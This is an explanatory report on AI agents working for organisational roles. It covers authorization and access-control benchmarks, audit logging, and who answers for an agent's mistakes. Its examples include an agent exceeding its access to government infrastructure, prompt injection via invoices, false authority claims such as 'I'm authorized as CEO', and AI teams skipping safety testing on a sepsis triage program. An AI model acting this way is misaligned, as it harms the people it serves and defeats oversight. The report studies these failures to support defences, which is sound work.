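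Two other benchmarks cover parts of the problem that Muses-Bench leaves out. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the scope a principal sets in ordinary language, when no outside system enforces that scope and the principal means no harm. For example, if Dana says "sort out Harlow's invoices", the agent must judge whether that includes changing Harlow's payment terms.

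*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests agents that work for one party, the principal, while talking to another. Its 75 tasks check for four failures: giving way under pressure, signalling the principal's motives, revealing facts the principal wanted to withhold, and refusing things the principal has authorised. The accounts-payable agent is in this position whenever it negotiates with Harlow, and a model that has learned to help whoever is talking to it may start to help the supplier.

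### Can a model learn a company's permissions?

Other researchers have asked whether a model can apply role-based access control itself. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark, OrgAccess, which used invented organisations with hierarchies and overlapping permissions. Even strong models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, struggled to apply several interacting rules at once. But Klisura and colleagues object that most earlier tests describe permissions in short text labels, so a model may appear to respect them and then fail on detailed rules and real data.

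They therefore used databases, where a program can work out the right answer. They took two existing collections of questions, Spider and BIRD, and created four roles for each of 233 databases. One role could read everything, one only some tables, one every table but only some columns, and one very little. For each question, the model had to write a database query if the role's permissions allowed it, and otherwise refuse.

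Klisura and colleagues compared three designs. In the direct design, one model read the policy and either wrote the query or refused. The two-step design used a model to write the query and then a model to check it against the policy. The third design used models trained on examples of permitted and forbidden questions.

The table gives refusal scores for the first two designs when the prompts contained no worked examples. The scores are again $F_1$ percentages, which fall when a model answers a forbidden question or refuses a permitted one.

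| Model | Spider, direct | Spider, two-step | BIRD, direct | BIRD, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.7 | 87.7 | 70.1 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 83.2 | 88.3 | 75.7 | 85.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3 | 87.1 | 63.3 | 83.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.9 | 87.4 | 55.2 | 81.6 |

Checking the finished query helped every model, probably because the checker only had to compare a list of tables and columns with the policy. The advantage was less reliable when the prompts included worked examples. For example, GPT-4o-mini then scored 83.2% on Spider with the direct design and 77.5% with the two-step design.

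The Mistral model trained on Spider had the best score on Spider, 93.3%, but it still answered 7% of the forbidden questions. On BIRD, where the databases and policies were new to it, it scored 66.3%, answered 19% of the forbidden questions, and was wrong in 44% of its refusals. Training on one set of permissions therefore didn't carry over well to another.

Longer policies also caused more errors. On BIRD, the two-step design with GPT-4o-mini scored 90% with short policies and 69% with long ones. The trained Mistral model fell from 77% to 55%. Large companies may have the same problem, since their policies are often long. Klisura and colleagues add that real rules are often incomplete, overlapping or ambiguous, while the rules they tested were clear.

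In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained models on two invented organisations with twenty roles each. In one, a chief executive supervised nineteen people directly. In the other, the chief executive supervised the staff through four managers. Each role could see whatever the roles below it could see.

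Researchers tested small text classifiers, language models that only answered "true" or "false" to a request for access, and language models that either answered the question or refused. The best overall accuracy was 90.0% on questions adapted from an existing collection and 89.3% on questions written by a model. The systems with these scores wrongly granted 19% and 25% of forbidden requests, respectively, and the 25% figure varied a great deal between training runs. Models that answered or refused were usually less accurate than models that only judged access.

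Nearly all the access classifiers rejected almost every request from a role that didn't exist in the organisation. In a real office, a more likely problem is that someone with a real role asks for something beyond their access, as Eli would if he asked for the controller's files. The best model rejected 82% of these requests on the adapted questions and 75% on the model-written ones. Requests in which the label for the person's role was corrupted, such as "01.02" instead of "1.2", were the hardest to catch. The best models rejected only 67% of them on the adapted questions and 65% on the model-written ones. Attackers could also try claims such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this". In a test with one Llama model, training on examples of such tricks raised resistance from about 70% to 87%.

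Almheiri and colleagues did not address changes to roles after training. In their design, a script adds the person's role to each message, so if Rosa replaces Dana, the company only has to update the script's records. But if the company takes a power away from the controller, it would have to retrain the model, which learned the old rule in training. In an ordinary payment system, an administrator could make that change by editing one setting.

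### Should companies enforce roles only outside the model?

There is a strong case for enforcing a rule outside the model wherever a program can check it. Klisura and colleagues used a program to calculate the right answer to every question in their tests. A database can apply the same kind of rule, and its decisions won't change after six rounds of pressure or become less accurate because the policy is long. There is little reason to accept even a 7% error rate from a model when the database can refuse every forbidden query.

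Controls outside the model also determine how much harm a mistake can do. Chen and colleagues point out that the coding agent Codex can ask for approval, have actions approved automatically or run with full access, so they measure authority for each configuration of an agent. In one version of their bank example, the Case Handler can pay directly, and the bank may lose money if the model in that position obeys the wrong person. In another, the Case Handler can only request a payment, which a reviewer can stop.

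Even if outside systems block everything a model isn't permitted to do, the model still needs to understand roles, because some permitted actions are wrong for the role. For example, the payment system lets the agent draft a payment to Harlow because it has no record of the chat message in which Dana asked for a delay. Dana could record the hold in the payment system, which would then refuse Eli's request, and the company should make this possible for common instructions. But no company can write an access rule in advance for every instruction people give agents, such as which supplier to call first, how firm to be with Harlow and which disputed charges to concede.

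Filtering people's messages by role doesn't solve this either. Suppose a filter passes only the on-call engineer's messages to the incident agent. Bob, who is now on call, orders a restart, and Alice, who no longer is, writes that the database is still being copied. The filter blocks her warning, and the restart ruins the copy. To pass her warning on to Bob as advice, the agent has to receive it, and the model has to distinguish information from an order.

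Models that are given the access rules can also be more useful. In *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar argue that simply filtering information by clearance level can harm both performance and privacy, and that models should be aware of the rules. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) gives another reason: a model may reject a question it could have answered from permitted data alone. If Eli asks what Harlow charges for paper but can't open the contract, a model that has been told this can look up the price on last month's invoice, if he's allowed to read it. A database that blocks the contract would only return an error.

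The safest arrangement is to tell the model what Eli may see and give it access only to that material while it works for him. If the model then makes a mistake about the rule, it won't leak the contract, because it can't read it.

Klisura and colleagues also conclude that models need both awareness of permissions and external checks. For an agent that works for a role, the company's systems should establish who is speaking, which roles they hold and who decides each kind of question, then check any action that is hard to undo. The model should use those facts to interpret what people say. For example, if Eli asks for the Harlow drafts, it should tell him that Dana has put them on hold and offer to ask her whether the dispute is over.

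## Who answers for what a role's agent did?

On Thursday, Eli asks the accounts-payable agent to draft a payment for Harlow's latest invoice, which is for $12,400. On Friday, Dana tells the agent to clear everything the company owes Harlow. The agent overlooks Thursday's draft and creates another for the same invoice. Farah, the joint controller, approves both, and Harlow receives $24,800.

Asking who is responsible for the extra payment could mean asking who caused it, who authorised it, or who must answer for it.

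Several people helped cause the double payment. If either Eli or Dana had made no request, the agent would have created only one draft. The company would also have paid only once if Farah had compared the drafts, or if the engineers who set up the agent had made it check for repeated invoice numbers.

Fewer people authorised the duplicate payment. Dana asked the agent to pay what the company owed. The company owed $12,400 only once, so the extra draft went beyond her instruction. But the company still authorised the payment, though nobody wanted it, because the agent had permission to create the draft and Farah had the power to approve it.

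Answering for the payment means explaining it, putting it right and accepting any consequences. Eli and Dana each made a reasonable request, so it would be unfair to blame them just for helping to cause the error. Farah should explain why she approved two identical amounts. Somebody should also explain why the agent had no check for duplicates. Knowing who caused and authorised the payment doesn't identify that person, so the company has to choose someone in advance.

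The answers differ even more if an invoice contains a hidden instruction and the agent sends money to a thief. The thief caused the payment but had no authority from the company, which still has to deal with the loss. In October 2026, NIST and two other United States agencies published guidance on incidents caused by AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, such as unauthorised financial transactions, and treats actions caused by an attacker's hidden instruction as instructed. This definition helps investigators decide whether the agent departed from its orders or followed someone else's, but it doesn't settle who must answer for the loss.

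### What a log entry must hold

To investigate the extra payment, the company needs a log entry for each draft with at least six fields:

| Field | Entry for Friday's draft | Question that fails without it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | `ap-agent` | Who caused it | Another agent or a person could have created the draft |
| Requester | Dana | Who caused it, who must answer | Nobody can tell whether to ask Dana or Eli about the request |
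| Role invoked | Controller | Who authorised it | Dana might have been speaking for the supplier on whose board she sits |
| Grant relied on | Finance's grant to draft payments | Who authorised it | The agent might have used a grant that finance had withdrawn |
| Policy version | Version 14 | Who authorised it | Reviewers might judge the draft by rules the company adopted later |
| Time | Friday, 15:20 | All three | Nobody can tell which request came first, or who held each role |

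When several people share an agent, companies can easily fail to identify who made a request. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes an invented example from an event held by the identity company Indicio. A household's AI assistant has the login for Sarah's airline account to watch fares. One night it spends 120,000 of her frequent flyer miles without her consent. The order could have come from her husband or from an intruder. Even if the assistant had its own key, the airline would know only which agent acted, not who gave the order. Indicio promotes its own remedy, but the problem is real and also affects Dana and Eli's agent.

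Even two complete entries wouldn't reveal the duplicate payment, because none of the six fields identifies the invoice. The log should therefore link each draft to its invoice and to the message that prompted it. Andy Kotz reports that two industry coalitions made a similar request to NIST, asking for a clear distinction between what a person intended and what an agent did. If the log recorded both, investigators could see that Dana asked the agent to clear a debt and that the agent paid part of it twice.

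The agent should not be able to edit the log, and the company should keep its own copy. In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, McMullen, who runs the identity company AmanTrue, argues that auditors need records they can verify independently of both the agent and its supplier. He gives the example of an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to infrastructure behind an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026. The agency responsible learned of the access only in September, when OpenAI reported it.

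NIST's position on these records has become more definite during 2026. In February, Booth and colleagues asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to ensure non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that people can't credibly deny what they did. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* identified practices that undermine such evidence. Sharing credentials with an agent makes it harder to hold anyone accountable, and asking for approval too often leads people to stop reading the requests, as Bucci and colleagues warned. If Farah approves two hundred drafts a day, the log proves that she clicked the button, but not that she compared the drafts.

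In October 2026, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. They also require a record of each agent's actions that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and it hasn't yet produced its practical guide.

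Tracing an agent to whoever launched it helps less when the agent works for a role. An administrator may have launched the accounts-payable agent two years ago and had nothing to do with it since. The company would need to trace Friday's draft to Dana's request, and the missing check to whoever now looks after the agent.

### How companies identify agents and assign responsibility

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports the results of an online survey about AI agents that the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit organisation, ran in January 2026. The survey received 228 responses from IT and security professionals at organisations of various sizes and locations. Aembit, which sells identity and access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The description of the method omits how the alliance found its respondents,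 so the percentages may not be typical of companies in general.

Many organisations identify agents in more than one way. Some 52% use an identity that belongs to an application or a running program, 43% use a shared service account, 36% give the agent its own identity, and 31% let it act under a person's identity. Another 12% of respondents were unsure. Baron notes that when agents use shared accounts or people's identities, it is harder to tell an agent's actions from a person's.

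In one survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation could very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Indicio's Trevor Butterworth later cited the survey as showing that 68% could not tell them apart. That overstates the finding, because the 68% may include people who can usually tell but not "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to their context or to whoever started them, although most of them agreed only somewhat.

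The survey also asked who is held responsible when an agent does something unintended:

| Who is responsible | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Security or IT team | 28% |
| Development or engineering team | 25% |
| Business or product owner | 18% |
| Unsure | 15% |
| Several teams share responsibility | 9% |
| The person who made the request | 6% |

More than half of the respondents named a technical team as responsible. This makes sense if "responsible" means having to repair the agent, but less sense if it means having to explain a payment, since the IT team may know nothing about Harlow's invoices. The results don't separate these meanings. The respondents also worked in IT and security, and finance managers might have answered differently.

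### A named sponsor or an answerable role

One proposal is to give every agent a named human sponsor, because a company can question or discipline a person but not a position such as "controller". If Dana is the sponsor, the company can ask her why the agent had no duplicate check, and discipline her if she ignored warnings. Colleagues also have someone to call while the agent is still making mistakes.

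*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes an invented case in which a team in a hurry gives a procurement agent an existing account with broad permissions. Within two weeks, the agent has placed orders that break the company's limits, awarded contracts without competition and changed suppliers' bank details. Investigators have chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs, but none of these shows clearly what happened.

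Bradshaw's agent also had excessive permissions and credentials that lasted too long, so a sponsor alone would not have prevented the damage. But a sponsor might have questioned both before the agent started work. Surace, an executive quoted by Enterprise Security Tech, wants a human owner to approve what each agent can do, which systems it can reach and what risks it may take. Requiring this approval might also help companies find agents they have lost track of. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems.

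The alternative is to make the role answerable. A company can replace a sponsor who leaves, but it can't make a former employee repair an agent. The role's duties, records and budget stay with the company.

A named sponsor may also have little control over the agent. Dana decides what the agent should pay, but engineers program its checks, an administrator sets its permissions, and an outside firm supplies the model. If the company names Dana as sponsor without giving her power over any of these, she can be blamed for other people's decisions.

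Outside suppliers also complicate the law. Anita Srinivasan (2026), in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that emerging liability rules for AI agents are based on the assumption that one agent acts alone. But an agent may divide a request among specialist agents from several companies. If an outside firm's agent had created the duplicate draft, Dana might not have been able to see that agent's instructions. McMullen's proposal allows both approaches, since he would tie each agent to an accountable "person or institution".

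When a role or a group is answerable, everyone may assume somebody else is dealing with the problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

### What happened when AI teams had a safety lead

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents but behaved worse by ethical and safety standards. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether diffusion of responsibility partly explained the worse behaviour.

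In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, who each worked on one part of the program. They used five Anthropic models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

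The teams' programs caught fewer cases, by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In transcripts of the Mythos Preview runs, the teams tested the complete program less often and so found fewer failures. They were also less likely to try to fix the failures they found.

In one version, the project manager made one coder the safety lead, with a duty to make the whole program safe and the power to change any file. In another, the manager first wrote a document setting out what safety required. The table shows how much larger a share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team did, in percentage points. The last column shows how much of that gain remained after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

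| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the lead's benefit therefore seems to come from making sure somebody tested the whole program and fixed it. The document seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious.

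The arrangements that failed are equally relevant to the dispute over sponsors. Telling every coder they were personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not close the gap. Requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager, who could read the files but not edit them, did not close it either. The lead had both a clear duty and the power to act on it, and the experiment did not test a lead who had only the duty.

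The evidence has limits. On the sepsis task, the lead alone had uneven results with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1, and only the lead and document together worked reliably. The gaps were smaller, from 3 to about 17 points, in another task where agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap there only for Opus 4.7. The model that labelled the sepsis transcripts also had each program's performance results, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

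These results suggest, but don't establish, that naming a human owner could help. Research on people offers some independent support. tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 85% of participants helped someone having a seizure when they thought nobody else could hear, but only 31% helped when they thought four others could. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) argues that similar management techniques may work for people and AI systems, because developers take inspiration from people when they design these systems.

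But a human sponsor's job differs from the safety lead's. The lead worked inside the project and could fix the program before anyone used it. A sponsor may look after twenty agents alongside another job, and may hear of a mistake only after the payment has gone out. Sponsors also have careers to protect, which could make them more careful or more inclined to hide mistakes. The seizure experiment is also an imperfect comparison, because it tested how people react to a sudden emergency, while a sponsor has a continuing duty. None of this research measures how many wrong payments a named sponsor would prevent.

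### A role with a named holder

A company can combine the two proposals by making a role answerable for the agent and recording who holds that role on each date. The controller would be the agent's sponsor, so Dana would be answerable until she left and Rosa from her first day. Colleagues would always have a person to call.

Suppose Dana turned off the agent's check for duplicate payments in March because it was delaying urgent payments. Rosa takes over her role in June, and in July the agent causes a double payment. Rosa has to stop the agent, recover the money and turn the check back on, because those duties belong to the role. She shouldn't take the blame for Dana's decision unless she had a fair chance to discover it and left the check off. Only Dana can fully explain the decision, and she no longer works there, so the company should have recorded her reasons in March.

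This arrangement works only if the role's holder can pause the agent and get other teams to correct it. Engineers should still answer for faulty code, and administrators for permissions they set wrongly, but the controller should make sure somebody fixes the problem. If Dana and Farah are joint controllers, the company should name one of them as sponsor, so that neither leaves the job to the other.

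A role that changes hands every week is a poor sponsor for an agent. A flaw in the incident agent could last for months because each on-call engineer could reasonably leave it for the next. Alice and Bob should answer for the orders they give while on call, but the head of engineering should answer for the agent's lasting rules and for finding out why it keeps restarting the wrong server.
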